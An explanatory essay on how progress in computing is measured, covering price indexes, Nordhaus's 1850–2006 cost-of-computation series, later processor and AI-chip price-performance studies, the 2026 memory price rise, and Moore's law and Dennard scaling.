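# Measuring progress in computing: cheaper and smaller machines versus more capable ones

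## What it means for computing to improve

Computing has improved in two ways since the middle of the nineteenth century. Calculations have become cheaper and the machines that perform them smaller, and machines can now do things, such as producing images from medical scans, that no machine could do before at any price. Economists, engineers and AI researchers have measured both kinds of improvement, often under the same name, and the rates they report run from a few per cent a year to a factor of several dozen. Part of that spread reflects real differences in the rate of progress, and part arises because the researchers asked different questions.

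### One column of figures, four questions

In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a test of a common office task, listing and adding a column of figures. A clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reprints the result because comparisons of early machines with people are rare. Burroughs sold the machine, so the sixfold speedup may be slightly overstated.

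The fixed-task cost, which is what it costs at a given date to do one unchanging task to one unchanging standard, fell to a sixth of its earlier level, counting the clerk's wages but not the price of the machine. Fixed-budget performance, which is how well a task can be done for an unchanging sum of money, rose sixfold, so a week's wages now bought what had been six weeks' worth of adding. Frontier capability, which is the best that any system can do at a given date whatever it costs, hardly changed, because an insurance company with money to spend could already have hired more clerks. The machine also didn't add to the kinds of task that machines could do. According to Nordhaus, virtually every commercial machine did only addition until the Second World War.

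The cost of a fixed task and the performance a fixed budget buys can both be read from one curve, which plots how well a task gets done against how much someone spends on it. Better technology shifts this curve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies this to training AI models, with performance = f_a(f_h(i)). Here *i* is the sum invested, f_h is the hardware function, which turns dollars into arithmetic operations, and f_a is the algorithm function, which turns operations into performance. When either function improves, the curve moves left, so the same result costs less (the access effect), and up, so the same money buys a better result (the performance effect). Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

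The fall in cost and the rise in performance need not be similar in size. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement is insignificant. The cost of reading digits can keep falling for decades while the performance that a fixed budget buys stays the same.

Frontier capability also depends on how much people are prepared to spend. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, far faster than hardware was getting cheaper. The range of tasks a model can perform is even harder to infer from a trend. Pilz and colleagues argue that a language model's score at predicting the next word improves smoothly, while its ability to solve programming problems may appear abruptly.

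A computer can be made much smaller with almost no change in what it can calculate. For the fiftieth anniversary of ENIAC, the early electronic computer, students at the University of Pennsylvania rebuilt the whole machine on a single chip. The university's *ENIAC-on-a-Chip* gives the chip's size as 7.44 by 5.29 millimetres, with about 174,569 transistors. The original weighed 30 tons, according to the Science Museum Group's *E.N.I.A.C on a Chip*, the catalogue entry for one of the chips. The students followed the old architecture as closely as they could, down to its base-10 arithmetic, so the chip's design adds no new kind of calculation.

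### Why the answers diverge

In an invented example, task A costs $100 in year 0 and task B would cost $1,000,000, so nobody does B. By year 10, A costs $1 and B costs $100. Computing has become 100 times cheaper measured by A, the old task, and 10,000 times cheaper measured by B, the new one. Both figures are correct for the same machines over the same ten years.

Economists know this as the index-number problem. A price index compares what a basket of goods costs at two dates, and somebody has to choose the basket. Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, gives the two natural choices. The Laspeyres index takes the quantities people bought at the earlier date, and the Paasche index takes the quantities they bought at the later one. With p for prices, q for quantities and subscripts for the two dates:

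Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

In the example the year-0 basket holds only A, so the Laspeyres index falls to 1/100. Suppose people buy 1,000 of A and 10 of B in year 10. That basket costs $2,000 at year-10 prices and would have cost $10.1 million at year-0 prices, so the Paasche index falls to 1/5,050. Diewert's chapter opens with the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1888 remark that there are "as many kinds of average as there are purposes". Diewert describes the two formulas as "equally plausible" and recommends their geometric mean, the Fisher index, where a statistical agency has to publish a single number. By the Fisher index, computing in the example became about 711 times cheaper. This is a sensible compromise, though no price in the example fell 711-fold.

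A price index based on the old basket of goods usually falls less than one based on the new basket, because buyers move towards whatever has become cheaper. Nordhaus expects the same of computing. An index based on addition alone would look much like the one in his study, but an index based on today's mix of tasks, which people a century ago could not have carried out, would have fallen faster.

Neither formula works once we add a task C that no machine can do in year 0 and that costs $5,000 in year 10, because C has no year-0 price to divide by. Diewert's basic theory avoids this problem by assuming that no goods appear or disappear between the two dates. The usual fix is to fill the gap with a reservation price, the lowest price at which buyers would have bought none. Nordhaus's ideal index of computing would do this for every task not yet in use, if anyone had the data. But a reservation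 price reflects only buyers' demand, so it doesn't measure how far engineers were from being able to do C.

In the invented numbers, anyone with a million dollars could have had B in year 0. On the strict definition, then, only C adds to frontier capability over the ten years, however new B feels to the people who start buying it.

### Indexes and units

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score and compare systems. SPEC CPU2000, a test for personal computers, consisted of 26 programs, including a chess program, a word processor and a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei. A benchmark is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

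Building a long series therefore requires joining short ones into a chained index, using machines measured on both the old tasks and the new. If machine 2 adds ten times as fast as machine 1, and machine 3 runs a set of office programs five times as fast as machine 2, the chained index puts machine 3 at 50 times machine 1. Nobody ran the office programs on machine 1, which perhaps could not have run them. The 50 is the product of two comparisons on different tasks, so it need not be the speed-up on any single task.

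Official statisticians have the same problem measuring prices. A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product over time, such as one model of laptop in January and again in February. This compares like with like until the manufacturer drops the model. If the real price cut comes with the successor, an index that leaves out the change of model misses it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* acknowledges this bias in the older practice of temporarily removing changed items from the sample.

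A hedonic index uses regression to adjust for differences between old and new models. The statistician collects prices and characteristics for many products, estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic, and removes the part of the price change that comes from changed characteristics. Jack Triplett of the Brookings Institution gave an example in the National Research Council's *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005). UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, costs $400,000, and a fictitious successor with 1.5 times the performance costs $600,000. If the regression coefficient on performance is 0.7, the added performance justifies a price 1.35 times as high (1 + 0.7 × 0.5). The actual price is 1.5 times as high, and 1.5 / 1.35 = 1.11, so the adjusted price has risen by 11% rather than 50%. If the successor had 1.8 times the performance, the same calculation would give 0.96, a fall of 4%.

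The method treats a better computer as a larger quantity of computer. This works for speed and memory, which vary by degree, but less well for new abilities. Triplett conceded that for many features of a modern PC, economists had been able to record only whether the feature was present. The alternative is to price a basic operation directly, as Nordhaus does. The blog post *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* says this approach works across every kind of machine but ignores storage and input and output, which make up most of the cost of some systems.

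MIPS, a unit of computing speed, stands for millions of machine instructions carried out per second. By convention, the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer, is a 1-MIPS machine, and Nordhaus rates it at about 150 million times the power of a person calculating by hand. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with fractional parts, such as 2.5 × 3.14. Compute is the quantity of computing used to train or run a system, usually counted in FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a million seconds, or about twelve days, supplies 10²¹ FLOP. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training as the process by which an AI model learns from data, and inference as the use of the finished model to produce outputs. Training and inference draw on separate budgets, and a model can become cheaper to train without becoming cheaper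 to run. Price-performance is computing speed, or a test score, per dollar.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed result, with hardware held constant. By 2019, for example, researchers could match the image-recognition accuracy of AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 2.3% of the original training compute. As with dollars, one can also hold the compute fixed and measure how much the result improves, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the worry that here too the measured rate may depend on the choice of benchmark. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a piece of personal opinion in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, suggests that better training data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress in AI.

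### Converting growth rates

The studies express speed of change in at least four ways, and the figures differ widely when growth is fast. Nordhaus uses natural-logarithm growth rates. At low rates these are nearly the same as ordinary percentages, but a quantity that doubles in a year has an ordinary growth rate of 100% and a logarithmic rate of 69.3%, because e^0.693 = 2. Writers on AI often prefer orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, per year. Others give a doubling time, or a halving time for a falling quantity.

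Growth rates stated in different forms can all be converted to a yearly factor, f, the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year. A logarithmic rate of g per year (as a decimal) gives f = e^g, and a rate of s orders of magnitude per year gives f = 10^s. The doubling time in years is 0.693/g, or 0.301/s.

| Yearly factor | Logarithmic rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
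| 1.11 | 10% | 0.04 | 6.9 years |
| 1.41 | 35% | 0.15 | 2 years |
| 2 | 69% | 0.30 | 1 year |
| 10 | 230% | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| 57.5 | 405% | 1.76 | 2 months |

The bottom row is the headline figure from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a December 2025 blog post on the compute needed to train AI models to a fixed score. That compute is shrinking, so its entry in the last column is a halving time.

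The yearly fall in a price is easily confused with the yearly growth in what a dollar buys. *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* cites a price index for mainframes, the large computers of business and government, that fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983, and describes this as 23% a year for 33 years. If the price had dropped by 23% every year, it would have ended up about 5,600 times lower. The 23% is the yearly growth in what a dollar bought (1.23 to the 33rd power is roughly 922), and the matching fall in price is just under 19% a year. Logarithmic rates avoid this confusion because a rise and the fall that cancels it have the same size.

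### What a cost trend can forecast

In the invented example, the price of A falls by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and the price of B by 0.4. A forecaster in year 0 who knew B's price and assumed it would fall at the same rate as A's would expect B to reach $100 in year 20. It actually gets there in year 10, so the forecast is off by a decade. But the forecaster at least had a starting price, because B was already possible and the only question was when it would become affordable. The forecaster has no starting price for C, and more data on A would not provide one.

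The 60× post makes the same distinction when it defines catch-up as the time between someone first reaching a capability with a certain amount of compute and others reaching it with less. To predict a date for C from cost trends alone, a forecaster also has to assume that some particular quantity of computing will be enough for C and that somebody will know how to use it. The predicted date is only as reliable as those assumptions, even if the price trend is smooth.

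Falling costs help make new things possible. Developers can spend the savings on larger systems, and Bengio and colleagues note that giving a model more compute while it works on a problem lets it solve more complex ones. How much new ability a given saving produces is a separate empirical question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats capability and efficiency as separate quantities in a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, efficiency is output per unit of compute on those tasks, and neither can substitute for the other. Researchers who want to track capability have to measure it directly, for instance by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

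## The cost of a computation since 1850

The longest price series for computing runs from clerks doing arithmetic by hand to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, found prices and speeds for 253 devices, including the abacus, adding machines, mainframes and Dell desktops, and calculated the cost of a standard computation on each.

### A unit for clerks and computers

The unit of computer power is the speed of a person calculating by hand. Somebody who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit, and every machine's rating is a multiple of that. An engineer can time a machine's speed directly, whereas most economic measures of output start from a dollar value and correct it for inflation.

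No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus changed yardstick as the machines changed. Up to about 1944 he relied mainly on addition times. From the Second World War to about 1975 he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, and for later machines he used benchmarks, ending with SPEC CPU2000. A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec let him put plain arithmetic speeds on the same scale as the later tests:

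power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × add time + multiply time)/8]

Moravec defined computing power as the information a machine delivers per second. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a program does seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is the information per operation, in bits. Word length is the size of the numbers the machine handles in one step, and longer numbers carry more information. Memory enters as a logarithm because picking one location out of 1,024 takes ten bits and picking one out of 2,048 takes eleven, so doubling the memory adds one bit. The 6 is a fixed allowance. Moravec assumed 32 instructions, which take five bits to choose among.

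The formula rates a clerk at almost exactly 1. A five-digit number holds about 16.6 bits, half of which is 8.3. Nordhaus lists the clerk's memory as 3.3 bits, or one decimal digit, and the logarithm of that is 1.7. Adding these to the constant 6 gives a numerator of 16.0. The denominator, the average operation time, is (7 × 7 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds.

Knight's formula also includes the time a machine spends reading data in and writing results out, which a faster processor does nothing to shorten:

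power ≈ 10⁶ × {[(word length − 7) × memory] / [calculation time + input-output time]}^½

The exponent comes from *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study. The 2007 article prints the formula without it, so doubling a machine's memory would double its power instead of multiplying it by 1.4. Knight based his mix of operations on 100 scientific problems run on two IBM machines and nine commercial programs run on another. His data have since disappeared. The 2002 draft also criticizes measuring performance in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), because some instructions accomplish far more than others. Nordhaus compares this to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

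An index chained through this many links could accumulate large errors over a trillionfold change. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, these timings make the Dell 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ by the chained index.

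The agreement is good, but the check is less direct than it looks, because Moravec's formula is itself one of the measures. The Dell added two five-digit numbers in about a third of a billionth of a second, while the clerk needed seven seconds. This speedup of 22 billion is roughly a nineteenth of the machine's rating. Much of the difference comes from faster multiplication, more memory and longer words. Over a century and a half, a factor of 19 adds only about two percentage points a year, so it hardly changes the growth rate, though it matters to anyone who wants to measure only the cost of an addition.

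### From speed to price

To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus charged each machine an annual rent of 10% of its price for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumed that it ran for 2,000 hours a year. A $2,000 computer therefore costs $400 a year, or 20 cents an hour, plus estimated running costs. Ten per cent is a low depreciation rate for machines that newer ones outclass within a couple of years, but a rate of 40% would make the rent only two and a half times as high, a small difference compared with the changes he reports.

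A clerk would need 278 hours to do a million standard computations, at a cost of about $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer could do them for about $0.00000000006, a seven-trillion-fold fall in cost. Speed rose about two-trillion-fold. Measured in hours of work at the going wage, the cost fell further, by 73-trillion-fold, because wages had also risen.

Averaged over the whole period, these changes come to between 18% and 21% a year, but hardly any decade looked like the average. Nordhaus estimated the trend separately for each period (all rates are logarithmic):

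| Period | Yearly fall in the price of a computation | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data about as well. Relays and vacuum tubes replaced gears around then, and stored programs soon followed. The older machines could be slower than an abacus. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry raced the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. On columns of 50 numbers, the abacus averaged 75 seconds and the calculator 120.

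The evidence on how sharply progress accelerated in the 1940s is thin. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. He estimates the total gain from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimates that calculation sped up a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a further millionfold by 1980, which works out at 17% a year before 1940 and 35% a year after. Moravec's figures also show an acceleration, but in them the rate of progress doubles in the 1940s, whereas Nordhaus finds very little progress before then.

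The slowdown in the decade after 1975 is also doubtful. Nordhaus could not explain it. It begins about when he switched from Knight's formula to benchmark ratings, so a poor splice between the two measures might account for some of it. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a comparison of several long series, offers some evidence that the slowdown was real. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, using a dataset by John McCallum.

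AI Impacts found that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold about every five years over the post-war period, or 46% a year, which closely agrees with an early version of Nordhaus's study. The series share data, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Two of them grew out of Moravec's figures, and Nordhaus's 2007 version draws on McCallum. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a tenfold gain took 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar and 7.7 years in FLOP per dollar on a standard linear-algebra test.

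Supercomputers, the most capable machines for calculation, improved at a similar pace but cost much more per operation. The speed of the world's fastest machine rose from 59.7 billion FLOP a second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, or 63% a year. An IBM supercomputer that listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell PC of 2004. Buyers paid this premium to work on problems such as climate simulation, where the size of the machine limits the size of the model.

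### Why official prices fell more slowly

The official US hedonic price index for computers and peripherals fell by 18.7% a year after inflation between 1969 and 2004. The price of computer power in Nordhaus's series fell by 50.7% a year from 1969 to 2005. Over 35 years, a price would fall about 700-fold at the official rate and about 50-million-fold at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus points out that government statisticians adjusted for components, whereas he measured performance. A regression they used for desktop PCs until 2003 included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the computer came with items such as a modem or speakers, but no test of how fast the computer performed tasks. If the value buyers place on the parts rises more slowly than what the parts can do together, an index of this kind misses some of the improvement.

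Nordhaus thinks his rate differs from the official one mainly because most of what people buy in a computer is no longer computation. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, which was 27% of the $809 price of the Dell computer that contained it. The rest paid for the disk drives, ports, software, assembly, box and so on. If computation got cheaper by 57.5% a year, Nordhaus's rate for 1990 to 2002, and everything else in the computer got cheaper by 5%, an invented figure, an index weighted by what buyers spend would fall by about 19% a year. That is close to the official rate, so the two rates could differ this much without either being wrong.

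Two academic studies of PCs in the 1990s support his ranking of the reasons. One used component characteristics and found that prices fell 38.3% a year, while the other included performance and found 37.2%. Including performance made almost no difference, so the contents of the box probably explain more of the gap.

The extras also affect Nordhaus's series, because he divides the price of the whole computer by its speed. In his illustration, computation accounts for the full price of a 1965 DEC PDP-8 but only a quarter of the price of a 2005 PC. Leaving out the other three quarters would raise the fall in the cost of computation over those four decades from 45% to 48% a year.

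Each method suits a different purpose. Government statisticians want to turn the nation's spending on computers into a quantity of computers, and that quantity should include the drives and ports that people bought for $591. Triplett told the National Research Council's symposium that researchers had also tried timing samples of real jobs, but this proved very difficult because computers do many kinds of job and each user has a different mix. David McQueeney of IBM added that raising a home PC's clock speed no longer increased the work it did by much, because the rest of the system had not kept up. Buyers of such PCs therefore gain less from a faster processor than its speed rating implies.

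A hedonic index can't be extended back to 1850. Of the six characteristics that mattered most to computer users in 1999, only performance and memory have a history of more than a few decades, and network connections were brand new. Timing a fixed quantity of arithmetic is also more accurate than inferring the time from a list of parts. Nordhaus's rate is the better one for estimating what a large calculation will cost, while the official rate is better for deflating an office's equipment budget.

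### Whether the index understates progress

Nordhaus believes that an index of today's tasks would have fallen faster than his own, because computers now do work that they once could not. For example, he writes that Knight would not have dreamt of the quantum chromodynamics in SPEC CPU2000 in 1966.

One of his own comparisons suggests the opposite, at least over a short span. He joined several editions of WorldBench, a test that times ordinary PC programs, into one series for 1992 to 2002. Performance per dollar rose by 52% a year on WorldBench and by 62% on his index, a difference that amounts to a factor of 2.7 over ten years. The cost of these modern tasks therefore fell more slowly than the cost of a computation. The rates also depend on the test used. On the same 30 machines over eleven months, the measured improvement was 24% a year on WorldBench and 38% on SYSmark98, a rival office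 test, and the publishers could not explain the difference.

A larger gap in the argument is that the study leaves out the cost and the contribution of software, networks and input-output equipment. For an adding machine, this omits only the cost of a roll of paper, but for a modern task it can omit most of the total cost. If a job once took $100 of machine time and $100 of software, and now takes $1 and $50, its cost has fallen about fourfold while the cost of computation has fallen a hundredfold. The omission can also understate progress, since better programs can get the same answer from fewer operations, and networks have made possible services that nobody could have bought before at any price.

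Nordhaus is right that his index misses new kinds of task, and no adjustment to a price per computation could account for them. His inference that costs fell even faster than he measured is less well supported. It holds where machine time is nearly the whole cost of a task, as in a large simulation, but nobody has shown that it holds for office work.

He is more cautious about what the gains were worth. By his estimate, the computer power available per hour worked in the United States rose from about a thousandth of a unit in 1900 to one unit by mid-century and 10¹² by 2005. As computation got cheaper, people used it for less valuable purposes, so welfare grew far less than computer power did. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so even very fast improvement could do little for the wider economy until late in the century.

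Nordhaus closes the article by writing that, at current rates of improvement, computers are approaching the complexity and computational capacity of the human brain, and he cites Moravec for the comparison. His series is relevant to capacity, but it doesn't measure complexity or what a machine with the capacity of a brain could do.

### Processors from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022. They took processor speeds from three editions of the SPEC benchmark and matched them to prices from retail and enthusiast websites, including old copies of one site's price list in the Internet Archive. They then linked the editions to put the scores on a single scale. For example, a Cisco server scored 83 on one of the 2006 tests and 9.86 on its 2017 replacement, so a computer that scored twice as high on the 2017 test counts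 as 166 on the older scale.

Coyle and Hampton's figures look far lower than Nordhaus's, and much of the difference comes from the units. They report that the cost of computation on a processor fell by an average of 19.5% a year from 2000 to 2005, 9.0% from 2005 to 2015 and 1.4% from 2015 to 2022. These percentages are changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost, so "19.5%" means 0.195 orders of magnitude. Over the 22 years they add up to almost exactly two orders of magnitude, which is the total fall that Coyle and Hampton give. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, which give a figure 2.303 times as large for the same change. The next table converts everything to his units.

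| SPEC test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number arithmetic, many jobs at once | 58.6% | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| Whole-number arithmetic, one job | 25.4% | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| Floating-point, many jobs at once | 59.8% | 24.0% | 9.6% |
| Floating-point, one job | 35.6% | 19.2% | −14.0% |
| Average of the four | 44.9% | 20.7% | 3.2% |

After conversion to the same measure, Coyle and Hampton's rates for the two tests that run many jobs at once are within about two percentage points of Nordhaus's rate for 1995 to 2006. Without conversion, his 60.8% and their 19.5% would suggest that progress had slowed sharply around the turn of the century. The studies still don't match exactly, because Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced chips and used a sample that leans towards servers.

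The real slowdown came in the mid-2000s, when limits on power and heat stopped clock speeds from rising and manufacturers began to put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help a machine running many jobs much more than they help one running a single job, unless a programmer can split that job up. This is why the price of a computation fell faster in every period on the tests with many jobs. In the last period, the price of single-job floating-point work rose by 14% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses pushed up the price of suitable processors, and that pandemic shortages raised it further.

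That one negative figure lowers the average to 3.2%. Costs on the other three tests fell by about 9% a year between 2015 and 2022. The margin of error for whole-number arithmetic on a single job includes zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular user experienced.

The date of the slowdown is also less certain than the table suggests. Coyle and Hampton fixed the breakpoints at 2005 and 2015 in advance, so their method can be used to compare the periods but not to find when the change happened. The working paper's summary places the slowdown in the mid-2010s, although the paper's own average more than halves after 2005. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates it to 2010.

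Coyle and Hampton compare their results with an official producer price index that fell by only 6.0%, 5.1% and 3.1% a year over the same three periods, and conclude that official figures understated progress until 2015. That index covers a residual category of semiconductor devices, including parts such as wafers and heat sinks. A broader official index for semiconductors, which Nordhaus quotes, fell by 50.5% a year between 1990 and 2004. The years differ, but the choice of index probably explains some of the gap between their results and the official figures.

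Computing now also runs on graphics chips, which were originally built for video games and do many simple operations in parallel. AI developers have used them heavily since about 2010. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation on these chips fell by 32.8% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 18.8% a year from 2015 to 2022. The decline slowed, as it had for ordinary processors, but from 2015 it was still about six times as fast as theirs on average.

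Nobody knows how much of the world's computing each of the two kinds of chip performs, so Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions to combine their prices. The combined price fell by 4.3% a year after 2015 if graphics chips grew to 5% of use by 2022, and by 19.1% a year if they grew to 50%. A weighting based on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers gave a fall of 13.6% a year. The result varies more than fourfold with a weight that the researchers had to guess, and none of the three averages is relevant to a user who runs only one kind of program.

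Many firms now rent computing from cloud providers instead of buying their own machines. Coyle and Hampton tracked the price of two popular sizes of Amazon cloud machine in Britain, adjusted for the speed of the hardware. The price fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a competitor entered the British market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Competition can lower the price of a computation even when the technology has not improved.

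### AI chips and the memory shortage

The price of computation on the chips that now run AI systems has again fallen quickly. Epoch AI combined sales and prices for 24 chip models and found that the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. In Nordhaus's units that is 40% a year. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

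A longer comparison also gives a rate of 40% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power. The price per operation has fallen even though customers pay more for each chip.

The rise from 18.8% to 40% partly reflects another change in how performance is measured. Coyle and Hampton counted operations on 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does the same, and notes that AI training typically uses less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, using whichever precision gives the chip its highest result. This measure includes the performance of the specialised low-precision circuits on recent chips, so it is more useful to AI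 developers than to weather forecasters.

All these figures use theoretical peak speed. Actual speed depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper relative to Nvidia's chips, whose price includes a large profit margin. The purchase price also excludes the cost of electricity and buildings.

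In 2026 the price of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, rose sharply because AI data centres use large amounts of it and manufacturers could not keep up with demand. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 4.7 times that of a year earlier, on shipments only about 4% larger. Revenue per unit of memory was therefore about 4.5 times as high.

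The shortage soon raised retail prices. PCs sold for about 20% more on average in the first three quarters of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in the Chinese news report *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (凤凰网, 2026). IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% over the year, to $586. Its forecast for 2027 was $682, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

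Average selling prices exaggerate the change for any one device, because they also rise when manufacturers stop making cheap models. But official consumer prices, which are meant to hold quality constant, also rose. The computer series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) fell from 100 in December 2007 to 33.7 in December 2025, or 6% a year, then rose 4.6% in three months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that computer prices were rising at an annual rate of 25% by October. Counterpoint Research notes that computer prices had risen year on year only once in the previous 15 years, at the height of the pandemic.

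The fixed-task cost of computing rose in 2026 for households replacing a computer with one that does the same work. It is harder to establish whether the cost also rose for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still reports that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, but the data for that figure end at the end of 2025.

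## Smaller transistors and less energy per computation

Computation has become cheaper since the 1960s largely because manufacturers have shrunk transistors, the electronic switches in a processor. Smaller transistors cost less, and for about three decades they ran faster and used less power. They have also let computers fit in places where no earlier computer would, so a smaller machine is sometimes more capable.

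### What Moore counted

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, or chips. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. A package costs about the same whatever it contains, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But each added component also makes a defect more likely, and beyond some number the cost per working component rises again. In 1965 components were cheapest at about 50 per chip. Moore expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

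Gordon Moore first estimated that the number of components on a chip doubled every year, based on a line through five data points for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and Moore's law now usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Moore's forecast was about the number of components, though he also expected speed and usefulness to improve and wrote that home computers and "personal portable communications equipment" would follow. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009) points out that he never made the popular claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months. *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (Hutcheson, 2006) quotes Moore's remark that the term "Moore's Law" had come to cover "almost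 anything related to the semiconductor industry" that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

Each new generation of manufacturing cut the smallest dimension on a chip by about 30%. A transistor therefore took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and about twice as many fitted in the same space. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that this lowered the cost of making a transistor by 20% to 30% a year.

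Moore thought that the tolerances of 1965 allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, or about 390 per square millimetre. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, a leading AI chip of 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimetres each, or about 130 million per square millimetre. Density rose about 330,000-fold in 60 years. The count on one piece of silicon rose much more, from 50 components to 104 billion, because manufacturers also made chips larger and filled them more completely. The count doubled every 1.9 years on average, but this compares Moore's figure for the cheapest chip with a chip close to the largest that anyone can print.

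### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, k. Dennard scaling, as engineers call the result, has four steps:

1. The transistor's capacitance, the charge it takes per volt, falls by k.
2. It switches k times as fast, because it has less charge to move over a shorter distance.
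3. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k³.
4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. It falls by k², exactly as much as the transistor's area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

When transistor dimensions shrank by 30%, the scaling factor k was about 1.4. The same area of silicon then held twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, so it could perform about 2.8 times as many switches per second without producing more heat.

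The scheme depends on lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage rises exponentially as designers reduce the voltage at which the transistor turns on. By the early 2000s leakage was using so much power that designers could barely lower the voltage further. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k. If the clock also runs k times as fast, each transistor uses as much power as before, and fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. Even if the clock speed stays the same, each square millimetre produces 1.4 times as much heat. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the additional transistors for more cores.

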